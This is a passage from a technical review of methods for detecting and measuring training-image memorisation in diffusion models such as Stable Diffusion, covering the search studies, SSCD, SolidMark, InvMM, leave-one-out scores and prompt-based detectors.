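The calibrated distance works better than the ratio when an image has few duplicates, but it fails when there are many. In the example above, with the original at 2, its duplicate at 2.1 and 48 other neighbours at 9, the score is 0.46, which still clearly indicates a copy. The score rises with each additional duplicate among the 50 neighbours, and passes 1 when there are about 36. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion occurred at least 100 times in its training data. For images like these,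 the calibrated distance would fail as badly as the ratio, so the plain pixel distance is safer.

Duplication only partly explains copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of copied images in about a million samples fell only from 1,280 to 986. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that the effect of duplication must depend on how unevenly images repeat, since a dataset in which every picture occurs 1,000 times should produce the same model as one in which each occurs once, given the same number of training updates.

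### What the early searches found

Somepalli et al. and Nasr et al. published the first large searches within two months of each other, and Gu et al. followed later in 2023.

| Search | Model | Images generated | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9,000 | SSCD above 0.5 | About 170 generated images (1.88%) |
| Nasr and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 175 million | Pixel distance up to 0.15, plus inspection by eye | 109 training images |
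| Nasr and colleagues | Imagen | 500,000 | Groups of near-identical outputs | 23 training images |
| Nasr and colleagues | 16 CIFAR-10 models | 1.05 million | Calibrated distance | 1,280 training images |
| Gu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 model, no labels | 10,000 | Ratio below one third | 0% of generated images |
| Gu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 model, one label per image | 10,000 | Ratio below one third | Over 65% of generated images |

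The two Stable Diffusion studies measured different things, so their results, nearly 2% of samples and 109 images in 175 million, do not contradict each other. Somepalli and colleagues used the captions of randomly chosen training images as prompts and counted any generated image that shared an object or a background with a training image. Nasr and colleagues used the captions of heavily duplicated images, generated 500 pictures from each, and counted only near-identical copies of whole images.

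The 1.88% is probably too low even for the looser definition. Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million training images, less than 0.6% of the total. They found that Stable Diffusion could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. However, captions from the training data may produce more copying than ordinary prompts do. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa from the training set about 20% of the time. When one of the 9,000 generated images copied a training picture, it was never the picture whose caption had served as the prompt.

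Among the close matches, the copied training image occurred 34.1 times in the training set on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random training image.

Nasr and colleagues could not feasibly compare 175 million generated images with 160 million training images, so they first looked for suspicious outputs without using the training set. If at least 10 of the 500 images from one prompt were nearly identical despite their different starting noise, they flagged the group as a likely copy. To stop plain grey backgrounds from making unrelated images look alike, they divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the least similar pair of corresponding tiles. They then compared the flagged images with the training data. None of the 50 highest-ranked matches was a false alarm, but the filter would miss any picture that the model copies in fewer than one in 50 attempts.

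The counts in the table don't give a fair comparison of Imagen and Stable Diffusion, though Nasr and colleagues conclude from them that Imagen memorised significantly more. On Imagen they tried only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, where copying is most likely, but on Stable Diffusion they tried 350,000. They found more convincing evidence when they tried the training images least like any others, recovering 3 of 500 from Imagen but none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion.

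Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a widely used type of diffusion model, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Without labels, none of its samples counted as copies. When they gave each training image its own label, a number that carried no information about the picture, over 65% did.

The formula for the minimum of the loss explains why labels can increase copying. For a given label, the prediction that minimises the loss is a weighted average of only the training images with that label. If only one image has the label, the prediction is that image, whatever the noise. Even meaningless labels can have this effect. When Gu and colleagues used 5,000 training images, copies rose from about 10% of samples when all images shared a label to over 90% with 1,000 labels assigned at random.

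Text-to-image models may copy partly because a detailed caption is close to a unique label. Gu and colleagues tested this idea by training Stable Diffusion further on 400 photographs from ten categories. They found that 22% of samples were copies when every photograph had the caption "a picture", and 47% were when the caption also named the category. With 2,000 photographs, both rates were well below 1%. LoRA, a kind of further training that takes less compute and adjusts only a small set of added weights, produced far fewer copies and often none.

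All these figures describe old or small models. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extended the search to Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and recovered training images from all three. But Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because they knew of no collection of memorised images for any newer model. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) applies the ratio rule to networks trained on 4,096 greyscale faces. Current image and video generators differ from these models in size, training data and filtering, so 1.88% and 109 images are not reliable estimates for them.

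### False alarms from plain images

Calibration was meant to stop plain images, such as blue skies, from being mistaken for copies. To test this, Kriplani and colleagues generated 5,000 images from pretrained CIFAR-10 models and examined the ten with the lowest calibrated distances. Most were blurry and almost a single colour. They matched equally plain training images but reproduced nothing specific to them. Kriplani and colleagues conclude that the measure is not a satisfactory detector of pixel-level memorisation.

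That judgement is a little harsh. Nasr and colleagues found 232 and 301 copied images per million samples from two pre-trained CIFAR-10 diffusion models. At that rate, 5,000 samples would contain one or two copies, perhaps a few more if some images came up repeatedly, so most of any ten closest matches had to be false alarms. The experiment does show which images cause false alarms, and that somebody has to look at the matches before reporting a count.

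The calibrated distance also misses copies. Ross and colleagues searched for memorised CIFAR-10 images using both SSCD and the calibrated distance. The two gave very different results, and each missed many copies. They pooled the candidates from both and labelled them by hand. Nasr and colleagues had also tried other measures on CIFAR-10, including one based on the image-and-text network CLIP, and found none that identified copies reliably.

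### SSCD on brain scans

SSCD's developers trained it on ordinary photographs. Kriplani and colleagues think it should probably be used only on similar data, such as ImageNet or the LAION web images used to train Stable Diffusion.

Copies are hard to detect among medical scans because a network trained on photographs barely distinguishes one healthy brain from another, and the small differences identify the patient. Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) tested several measures on brain scans in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*. To cause copying, they trained a diffusion model on up to 15 copies of each scan and gave each scan a unique caption. Three experts then labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated scans as different, similar or duplicate.

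A method based on SSCD found every duplicate, but it also labelled most other pairs as duplicates, so only 29% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 30% when averaged over the three labels. Better thresholds would probably not have helped, because a threshold-independent measure of the separation between the three groups' scores was close to zero.

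Scardace and colleagues' own measure, DeepSSIM, starts from an older formula called the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure at matching positions in two images. SSIM is slow and requires the images to line up. DeepSSIM is a network that learns to imitate it:

1. Take a real and a generated scan, align them, and calculate their SSIM.
2. Flip, rotate or change the contrast of each scan at random.
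3. Train the network so that the similarity of its two outputs equals the SSIM from step 1.

The network learns to estimate how similar two scans would be if they were aligned first. A pair that scores at least 0.85 counts as a duplicate, and one that scores between 0.6 and 0.85 counts as similar.

DeepSSIM's F1 score was 82% on aligned scans and 81% after random flips, rotations and contrast changes. Plain SSIM's score fell from nearly 100% to 30%. DeepSSIM took about a minute to make comparisons that took SSIM almost ten hours.

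SSIM agreed almost perfectly with three human experts on what counts as "similar", which is odd. Scardace and colleagues attribute this to the perfect alignment of the scans. If SSIM had any influence on how the experts labelled the pairs, the test would favour DeepSSIM, which was trained to imitate it. DeepSSIM also benefited from training on scans from the same generator. It needs retraining for every new kind of image. On chest X-rays, a retrained version had an F1 score of 77% on aligned images, and 61% of its duplicate detections were correct.

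A similarity threshold can fail to transfer between datasets even when both contain ordinary photographs. Somepalli and colleagues found plenty of copying above 0.5 on Stable Diffusion. When they generated 100,000 images with a model trained on ImageNet, the similarities stayed below 0.65, and they found close resemblances but no exact copies among the highest-scoring images. The highest scores were in categories such as theatre curtains and bananas, where all the photographs look alike.

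Calculating how similar the training images are to each other helps avoid mistaking ordinary resemblance for copying. Somepalli and colleagues did this for models trained on celebrity faces. With 300 training faces, most generated images were far closer to a training image than the training images were to one another. With the full dataset, the two sets of similarity scores largely overlapped, so a high score there may only reflect the general resemblance between faces.

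### Percentiles, maxima and counts

A search produces one similarity for each generated image. Researchers who test ways to reduce copying want to summarise these similarities in a single number, and several have used the 95th percentile of the SSCD similarities, the value that 5% of the generated images exceed.

The 95th percentile of the similarity scores can stay the same while copying disappears. Suppose that out of 10,000 generated images, 400 are copies with a similarity of 0.9, another 200 score 0.4, and the rest score less. The 95th percentile is the 500th highest score, which is 0.4. If a change to the model lowers the scores of the 400 copies to 0.45, they are no longer copies, but the 500th highest score is still 0.4. Kriplani and colleagues give a similar example, in which the reduction shows up at the 96th percentile but not at the 95th.

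The example is realistic. Only 1.88% of Somepalli and colleagues' Stable Diffusion images had similarity scores above 0.5, so the 95th percentile of the scores doesn't reflect the copies in that collection.

Some researchers instead report the highest similarity, but this depends on a single image and tends to rise with the number of images generated. Kriplani and colleagues prefer to count the images above each of several thresholds. With only one threshold, a method that moves many images from just above it to just below it looks successful, even though the images have hardly changed.

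### Copies of part of an image

A generated picture can contain a sofa from one training photograph in front of a wall from another. Somepalli and colleagues count this as copying because they think a copyright dispute would most likely be about a copied object.

Whole-image distances handle such pictures badly, for a mathematical reason. Suppose the generated image $G$ takes a car from training image $A$ and a tree from training image $B$. A good detector would place $G$ close to both. But every true distance obeys the triangle inequality:

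$$d(A,B)\le d(A,G)+d(G,B)$$

If $G$ were close to both $A$ and $B$, then $A$ and $B$ would be close to each other. They have nothing in common, so a search by whole-image distance must miss at least one of them.

To get round this, Somepalli and colleagues split each image's features into chunks that correspond roughly to regions, compared matching chunks, and kept the highest similarity. They tried this with DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images. In a comparison of ten networks, SSCD almost always found the original when half of an image was copied, scoring 99.9 out of 100. When a single object had been cut out, altered and pasted into another picture, its score fell to about 67, still the best of the ten. DINO with chunks scored 46 on that test but found more varied matches in Stable Diffusion's output, including some whose pixels differed a good deal.

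Webster describes another kind of partial copy, the "template verbatim", in which the model reproduces most of a training image but varies some part of it. To identify one, the evaluator has to retrieve the original and mask out the part that varies. Webster found template verbatims even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

For some purposes it matters which part the model copied. A plain studio background is harmless, while a copyrighted character might not be. Di and colleagues' method, FB-Mem, separates the foreground from the background in both images and compares them with a version of SSIM that works at several scales:

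1. If the whole images are similar enough, the result is a verbatim copy.
2. If not, and the foregrounds are similar enough, it is a foreground copy.
3. If only the backgrounds are, it is a background copy.

Using FB-Mem, Di and colleagues found that three published methods for removing memorised images from a model's weights left many partial copies behind, especially in the foreground. They also found that, with 20 samples per prompt, some prompts produced copies of up to 17 different training images. An evaluator who compares each output only with the training image paired with its prompt would miss most of these copies.

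Di and colleagues' test data suggest that SSCD struggles with partial copies mostly because of the thresholds used. They generated 1,500 images from prompts known to cause copying and labelled each by hand as a verbatim copy, a partial copy or neither. SSCD almost always ranked partial copies above non-copies (AUC 0.992, TPR 99.3% at 1% FPR). The multi-scale SSIM they chose for FB-Mem did worse (AUC 0.962, TPR 85.6% at 1% FPR). Yet with the usual cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7, SSCD's F1 score on the same task was only 34%.

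The test was easier than a real search, because Di and colleagues compared each image with just 498 training images that they already knew the model had memorised. A search through millions of candidates would turn up many more accidental resemblances. FB-Mem compares pixels at the same position in each image, so it would probably miss an object that the model had copied and moved.

### What a rate of zero proves

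If a model copies with probability $p$ each time it generates an image, the chance of at least one copy in $m$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If a fraction $p$ of a model's samples are copies, the chance of finding none in $m$ samples is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/m$, so an evaluator who finds no copies can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/m$.

| Samples without a copy | Highest copying rate still plausible |
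|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% |

*TraceDiffusion* (2026), an example of the first row, generated five faces, found no near-duplicates in the training set by any of five measures, and concluded that the model does more than reproduce its training images. Five new faces are enough to support that conclusion, but a model that copies almost half the time could also produce them. Dodson and colleagues' network, which produced no copies in 256 samples, could still copy one image in a hundred.

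Gu and colleagues' 0% on CIFAR-10 came from 10,000 samples. Nasr and colleagues searched two pretrained models and found 232 and 301 copied images per million samples. At those rates, the chance of finding no copies in 10,000 samples would be up to 10% and 5% respectively. The zero is therefore only moderate evidence that EDM copies less than those two models, although Gu and colleagues saw it at every stage of training they checked. They may also have missed some copies, because they searched all of CIFAR-10, including duplicates, with the ratio rule, which can miss copies of duplicated images.

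Gu and colleagues tested whether 10,000 samples were enough, and found that the proportion of copies hardly varied between batches of that size. But they used models trained on 1,000 and 2,000 images, where about 92% and 61% of samples were copies. A batch of that size may be far too small to detect a rate of 0.02%.

The bound also assumes that the search finds every copy. If it finds only half of them, the highest plausible rate doubles, and if it covers only part of the training set, it misses copies of images in the rest. The bound holds only for the prompts and settings that the evaluator used. Stable Diffusion might produce no copies in 10,000 images from everyday prompts and still return a training photograph nearly every time somebody enters a particular name.

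Finding no copies is even weaker evidence that a particular training image was not memorised. Ma and colleagues point out that 10,000 samples cannot adequately cover the range of starting noise in a model of high-resolution faces. Even a million samples amount to only 20 per training image in CIFAR-10.

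## Measuring how strongly one chosen image is memorised

A model may have memorised training images even if a batch of its samples contains no close match to any of them, as van den Burg and Williams (2021) point out in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*. If a model reproduces a certain photograph from one starting noise in a million, a million samples still have a 37% chance of missing it. Prompting with its caption may not help either. Kriplani and colleagues note that a very common caption is unlikely to produce one particular image, and a model that takes no prompts cannot be steered towards an image at all.

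A model can reproduce a training image from other prompts even when the image's own caption fails. Ma and colleagues collected 50 heavily duplicated training images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not reproduce from their captions. They then used an optimiser to search for better prompts, which reproduced three of the images, from 53, 87 and 100 of 100 starting noises. Those prompts were blends of words that nobody could type. In the published version, they also found prompts made of real word fragments, meaningless to a reader, that reproduced some images from this group.

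### A border with a random shade

An evaluator can start from the image instead by covering part of it and having the model fill in the gap. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that models do this better for memorised images. But a model can also continue a blue sky or complete a face without having memorised the image. A simple image that the model has not memorised may be easier to complete than a complicated one that it has, so no single error level separates memorised images from the rest. The evaluator also has to judge whether the generated part matches the original, which involves the same difficulties as choosing a distance.

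SolidMark, the method of Kriplani and colleagues, avoids both problems by making the missing part a random number. Before training, the evaluator draws a key $k$ between 0 and 1 for each image and adds a grey border of that brightness, from black at 0 to white at 1. After training, the evaluator supplies the picture and its caption, has the model fill in the border, and takes the average brightness of the result as the model's guess $\hat k$. The guess is a hit if

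$$|\hat k-k|\le\delta$$

Nothing in the picture is related to the shade of its border, so the chance of a lucky hit is the same for a blue sky as for a crowded street. If the guesses are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, that chance is

$$2\delta-\delta^2$$

The probability of a hit by chance is 19% at a tolerance of $\delta=0.1$, 9.75% at 0.05, and about 1% at 0.005. A model that always output mid-grey would do slightly better, but no guess without information about the key has more than a $2\delta$ chance of a hit.

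Kriplani and colleagues acknowledge that some hits occur by chance, but they don't subtract these from the counts they report. The table gives the number of hits expected by chance in brackets.

| Model | Images tested | Hits at 0.1 | Hits at 0.05 | Hits at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 4-pixel border | 5,000 | 1,475 (950) | 762 (488) | 80 (50) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 16-pixel border | 5,000 | 1,085 (950) | 557 (488) | 68 (50) |
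| Stable Diffusion 2.1, 64-pixel border | 5,000 | 1,010 (950) | 498 (488) | 59 (50) |
| Small-photograph model (STL-10), 16-pixel border | 10,000 | 1,879 (1,900) | 977 (975) | 81 (100) |
| Face model without prompts (CelebA) | 5,000 | 924 (950) | 466 (488) | 37 (50) |

The Stable Diffusion models had trained further on 5,000 captioned web images. (Kriplani and colleagues describe the counts for different border widths as out of 10,000, but those models had only 5,000 training images.) The thinnest border gave the clearest sign of memorisation, with 525 more hits than expected at the loosest tolerance but only 30 more at the tightest. Any images for which the model had reproduced the exact shade would have counted as hits at every tolerance. The extra hits shrank roughly in proportion to the tolerance, so the model was mostly reproducing an approximate shade.

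The last two models did no better than chance. Kriplani and colleagues present the face model as evidence that SolidMark can measure memorisation without prompts, but that model's results are equally consistent with it having stored no borders.

To find out what the model was responding to, Kriplani and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or blurred the pictures before having the model fill in their borders. At the tightest tolerance, the number of hits fell from 68 to between 42 and 62. Rotating the pictures by one degree reduced it to 51 in one direction and 59 in the other, and turning them upside down reduced it to 47. They conclude that the model relied on the exact pixels rather than the subject, so SolidMark measures pixel-level memorisation. The fall to roughly the chance level supports this conclusion, but the count fell by at most 26, and luck alone typically moves such a count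 by about seven.

### Retesting methods that reduce copying

Kriplani and colleagues used SolidMark to retest four methods meant to reduce copying. All four alter the prompt during generation, by adding noise to its encoding, replacing or adding random words, repeating a word from the caption, or inserting random numbers. In the original tests, they lowered the 95th percentile of SSCD similarity by 4% to 16%. In the retest, the change in the number of hits ranged from −6.6% to +5.5%, and Kriplani and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly reduced pixel-level memorisation.

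The retest could hardly have found a reduction, because most of its baseline hits were expected by chance. At the tightest tolerance, the reported percentages correspond to a baseline of 55 hits, about 50 of which would be expected by chance. A method that removed all memorisation would therefore have removed only about five hits. At a tolerance of 0.05, the baseline was about 549 hits, with 488 expected by chance, so removing all memorisation would have reduced hits by only 11%. Subtracting the chance level before calculating percentages would have made this clear.

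The conclusion may still be right, for a simpler reason. None of the four methods changes the model's weights, and in SolidMark the evaluator supplies the picture, so the model depends much less on the prompt. Kriplani and colleagues give a similar explanation. A method can therefore make copying less likely in ordinary use without removing anything the model has stored.

### Where planted keys fail

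Duplicates distort the SolidMark score because each copy of a picture normally gets its own key. With 100 copies, the keys are so close together that almost any shade the model produces matches one of them. Comparing that shade with a single key would understate memorisation, because a model that had stored every copy would usually produce the key of a different copy.

Kriplani and colleagues tested a milder version with 50 pictures that each occurred two to five times. They made ten attempts per picture and counted a success if any attempt matched any of its keys. At a tolerance of 0.05, the success rate rose from 36% with two copies to 72% with five. They interpret this as SolidMark detecting the effect of duplication. But the chance that a single random guess matches at least one key also roughly doubles, from 19% with two keys to 40% with five.

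Kriplani and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on 200,000 web images, repeating some of them and giving all copies of an image the same key. Of the ten images that occurred 2,000 times, four were hits at the loosest tolerance, compared with about two expected by chance. Of the 1,000 images that occurred ten times, 176 were hits, compared with 190 expected. Either the model had not memorised even its most repeated images, or it had and SolidMark could not detect it. A direct search for copies of those ten images would help to determine which, and Kriplani and colleagues recommend using SolidMark alongside other measures.

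For an image chosen in advance, a guess within 0.005 of the key is fairly good evidence of memorisation, since it would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. It is much weaker evidence if the evaluator chose the image because it was one of the best matches among thousands.

SolidMark's main restriction is that the borders must be added before training, so it cannot test a picture in a model that has already been released. The model must also be able to fill in a missing border. Planted marks can serve as evidence of membership too, meaning that someone trained on a collection.

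### Searching for noise that reproduces the image

InvMM, an inversion-based measure of memorisation by Ma and colleagues, needs the trained model's weights but not its training set or a caption. It relies on the fact that different starting noises normally produce different pictures. The model has memorised a training image strongly if a wide range of noises all produce it, and weakly or not at all if only a very particular noise does.

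InvMM therefore looks for a distribution of starting noise $q$ from which the model always reproduces the target image $x_0$, while keeping $q$ as close as possible to the standard Gaussian distribution $p$ that ordinary generation uses:

$$\min_q\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim q}\big[d(G(\varepsilon),x_0)\le\beta\big]=1$$

Here $G(\varepsilon)$ is the image generated from noise $\varepsilon$, $d$ is a distance between SSCD features, and $\beta$ is the cut-off for a copy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Ma and colleagues restrict $q$ to Gaussians with an adjustable mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each value in the noise, which gives a simple formula for the score:

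$$\text{InvMM}=\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\log\sigma_i^2-1\right)$$

A value that keeps its ordinary mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 adds nothing. Shifting its mean to 1 adds 0.5, and halving its standard deviation adds about 0.32. A lower score means stronger memorisation.

The score also gives a lower bound on how often the model copies the image in ordinary use. If every noise drawn from $q$ reproduces the image, then at least a fraction $e^{-\text{InvMM}}$ of ordinary starting noises must do so too. A score of 5 would guarantee a copy at least 0.7% of the time. A high score guarantees almost no copying, but copying could still be frequent, because many noises outside $q$ might also reproduce the image. Ma and colleagues say that the true set of noises that reproduce the image seems to be more complicated than a Gaussian.

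Testing the condition at every step would be slow, so the algorithm uses the denoising error as a substitute:

1. Start with $q$ equal to the standard Gaussian.
2. Draw noise from $q$, add it to the target image at random timesteps, and measure how badly the model recovers the image.
3. Adjust the means and standard deviations to reduce this error plus $\lambda$ times the divergence. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search holds $q$ to the standard Gaussian.
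4. Every 10 or 50 steps, check progress. If the error has stopped falling, halve $\lambda$ to give the search more freedom. Otherwise, raise $\lambda$ slightly.
5. At the same checks, generate images from $q$. Stop as soon as they reproduce the target and report the score. If that has not happened after 2,000 steps, the score is infinite.

The search works better when the weight $\lambda$ changes than when it is fixed. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the search failed for 92.4% of the images in one set of faces and 99.7% in another. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0, it succeeded for all of them but moved $q$ further than necessary, which made the images look less memorised than they were.

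For a text-to-image model, the algorithm optimises a prompt together with the noise. Each position in the prompt can hold a blend of words from the model's vocabulary. The final score includes only the changes to the noise, not those to the prompt.

### How InvMM performed

Ma and colleagues tested InvMM on the same images used to test the plain denoising loss, 99 copied CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 others. InvMM's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.997, but at a 1% false-positive rate it identified 89.9% of the copied images, compared with 41.4% for the loss.

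The test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 compared 76 images from Webster's collection of memorised images with 50 random training images. Without captions, InvMM had an AUC of 0.994 and a TPR of 84.2%. With the training captions, both InvMM and the plain denoising loss separated the two groups perfectly. InvMM's advantage on Stable Diffusion is therefore that it does not need the caption, not that it is more accurate. With only 50 images in the comparison group, the TPR is weak evidence of how the measure would perform on thousands of images.

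In the CIFAR-10 test, SSCD often misjudged whether the tiny pictures matched, so Ma and colleagues reviewed the errors by eye and corrected the scores. The 99 positives were images that had already turned up in random samples, so the test shows only that InvMM's results match those of a direct search. It doesn't show that InvMM can find memorised images that a search would miss. The three images that appeared only with optimised prompts are better evidence that it can.

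Ma and colleagues also compared the images that a search had found in random samples with an equal number of images that had the lowest InvMM scores. On CIFAR-10, the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either was 0.817, which means that 89 of the 99 images in each group were also in the other.

The agreement on faces was much weaker than it looks. One model trained on 6,000 faces, with 600 of them repeated 20 times, reproduced 375 faces in 10,000 samples, and the overlap was 0.434. Assuming that the comparison covered the 600 repeated faces, choosing 375 of them at random would give an overlap of about 0.45. Another model reproduced 181 of its 250 training faces, with an overlap of 0.567, exactly what random choice would give. The search may partly explain this, since luck helps decide which faces appear in only 10,000 samples. The average score did change as expected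 when faces were repeated more often or training ran longer. So InvMM can show that one model memorises more than another, but its ranking of individual faces within a model has little support.

### Can an optimiser force out an image the model never stored?

With $\lambda$ set to 0, Ma and colleagues could almost perfectly reproduce even the Stable Diffusion images on which InvMM had failed, and they write that it is possible to invert everything in that model. Memorisation therefore has to be judged by how much the optimiser has to change to reproduce an image, since reproducing it by optimisation is not evidence of memorisation in itself.

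Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Finding Dori*, while testing whether memorised images survived attempts to delete them from the weights. They left the starting noise random and optimised the text embedding, the list of numbers that the language encoder makes from a prompt. As a control, they ran the same search for 100 photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, that the model had not memorised. After 1,000 steps, the model reproduced all 100 with an SSCD similarity above 0.7. The size of the embedding helps explain this result, since it has 59,136 adjustable numbers and the model's compressed version of an image has 16,384.

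But the memorised images took about ten steps and the COCO photographs took about 500, so Kowalczuk and colleagues stopped their searches at 50 steps. By then, at most 2% of non-memorised images had crossed the threshold. Limiting the size of the embedding only raised the number of steps needed to produce false copies, to 2,000 under one limit and 10,000 under a stricter one.

Another control shows that images resembling the model's usual output are easier to force out, even if they were never in the training set. Pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated from COCO captions took about 200 steps. A cut-off chosen on ordinary photographs could therefore give false alarms on images very typical of the model's output, and the 50-step limit may not suit other models.

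Ma and colleagues restricted their prompt search more tightly, letting it only blend the encodings of existing words. With random starting noise, it reproduced all 76 known memorised images at least some of the time, and 61 of them from every starting noise. It reproduced none of the 50 random training images. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, it found similar pictures but no copies.

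These experiments differ in whether their control images come from the training set. *From Modes to Memories*, which proposes another score for chosen images, compares 94 memorised images with 94 other training images. Every image is in the training set, so membership cannot explain a difference between the two groups. Measuring how often the search succeeds on an image the model has never stored requires control images from outside the training set.

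### Membership and memorisation come apart

Ma and colleagues ran such a control on a model trained on 6,000 faces, using InvMM to separate 600 of those faces from 600 unseen faces in the same collection. An earlier version took the unseen faces from a different collection, which made the comparison harder to interpret. SecMI, a method designed for membership inference, separated the two groups better than InvMM did. Some unseen faces had lower InvMM scores than some training faces, and the model reproduced the lowest-scoring unseen faces almost exactly.

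Ma and colleagues conclude that membership and memorisation are different. An image's denoising loss can be low enough to reveal that it was in the training set even though the model cannot easily reproduce it, while an image with a higher loss can be easy to reproduce.

The training faces with high scores support this conclusion, but the unseen faces are more of a problem for InvMM. A model cannot have memorised a picture that was not in its training set, unless the set contained a near-duplicate. More likely, InvMM measures how easily a model can produce an image, which depends on how typical the image is as well as on whether the model has stored it. A low score for a chosen image therefore needs to be compared with the scores of similar images outside the training set, so InvMM still requires some held-out data.

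Other researchers have also moved from testing prompts to testing images. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use inversion too, in *Image-Level Memorization Detection via Inversion-Based Inference Perturbation*. Dhanuka, Aithal and colleagues (2025) consider the existing criteria too dependent on particular caption-image pairs, so in *MAGIC* they propose an audit based on image compression.

### Training again without the image

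The most direct way to measure what a model owes to one image is to train it with and without that image. Van den Burg and Williams define the leave-one-out score as

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid D)-\log P(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

where $D$ is the training set and $P$ is the probability density that a trained model assigns to image $x_i$, averaged over several training runs. A score of 0 means that including the image made no difference. A score of 10 means that the image is about 22,000 times as likely when it is in the training set.

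Calculating this exactly for CIFAR-10 would take at least 50,000 training runs, one for each image left out. Van den Burg and Williams instead divide the images into ten groups and train ten models, leaving out a different group each time. They do this for ten random divisions, training 100 models in total. Each image is then in the training data of 90 models and missing from that of the other ten, and the score compares the averages for these two sets of models. This is practical for small models but not for models the size of Stable Diffusion. The score also applies to a training procedure rather than to any one finished model.

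Van den Burg and Williams say that the score applies to diffusion models, but they tested it on variational autoencoders. One of their models of handwritten digits had leave-one-out scores of up to 80, even though there was no gap between its training and test losses. Including the highest-scoring digit in the training set raised its likelihood from that of an extreme outlier to about that of an average digit. On CelebA, more than half of the highest-scoring 5% of faces had ordinary likelihoods, so the high-scoring faces were not just unusual images that the model had failed to fit.

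What counts as a high score is unclear. Van den Burg and Williams warn that scores may not be comparable between datasets, and they found that the range of scores can differ even between classes of object in the same dataset.

Ma and colleagues see a similar problem in every score based on the training loss. A plain sky is easy to denoise whether or not the model has seen it, while a cluttered street may have a high loss even when the model can reproduce it. In their CIFAR-10 test, the error in the predicted noise separated the 99 copied images from the others with an AUC of 0.981, but the error in the predicted clean image had an AUC of 0.180, far worse than guessing. These two errors differ only in how they weight each noise level. InvMM is meant to avoid this problem by comparing every image with the same standard Gaussian.

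The leave-one-out score had an AUC of 0.418 in that test and detected none of the copied images at 1% FPR. Subtracting the result without the image ought to correct for how easy the image is to denoise, so the failure needs another explanation. One is noise, because Ma and colleagues trained only ten models rather than 100, and another is probably duplicates. If a picture occurs several times in the training set, leaving out one copy changes very little, so the score is close to zero even though the model has memorised the picture. Van den Burg and Williams say they did not focus on memorisation caused by duplicates, but many of the images that diffusion models copy are duplicates. Leaving out all the copies at once would fix this, if the evaluator could find them.

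## Detecting memorisation from the model's internal signals

A company that runs an image generator may want to catch a copied training image before the user sees it. Searching the training set at every request is slow, and a company using somebody else's model may not have the training set. Several detectors avoid the search by using the network's internal calculations during generation. Most test whether a prompt is about to produce a copy.

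### How far the prompt moves the prediction

An ordinary prompt gives a different picture for each starting noise. A memorised prompt, meaning one that makes the model reproduce a training image, gives nearly the same picture every time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that such a prompt must be overriding the starting noise, and that this should show in the noise predictions. Classifier-free guidance already needs one prediction with the prompt and one without it, so they measured the distance between the two, averaged over $T$ steps:

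$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)\rVert$$

A high $d$ suggests a memorised prompt. (A backdoor trigger can override the noise too, so some backdoor detectors use similar signals, and an alarm alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.)

Wen and colleagues tested the score on 500 prompts known to make Stable Diffusion 1 copy training images and 2,000 other prompts. Computed from the first step of a single generation, the score had an AUC of 0.960 and a TPR of 76.0% at 1% FPR, and took 0.2 seconds. Using the first ten steps of four generations raised the AUC to 0.998 and the TPR to 98.2%. They also tested the method of Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, which looks for near-identical outputs. Even with 32 finished images per prompt, which took 79 seconds, its TPR was only 53.0%.

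The same score can show which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how sensitive $d$ was to each token, a word or piece of a word. In their examples, changing the two most influential tokens stopped the copying, while much larger changes to the rest of the prompt did not. Some of the influential tokens were symbols or trivial words that a user would be unlikely to suspect.

### Agreement between first steps, and attention

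Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, compared the first denoising step across different starting noises. For each starting noise $x_T^{(i)}$, they subtracted the noise from the network's prediction of it:

$$\delta^{(i)}=\varepsilon_\theta(x_T^{(i)},c)-x_T^{(i)}$$

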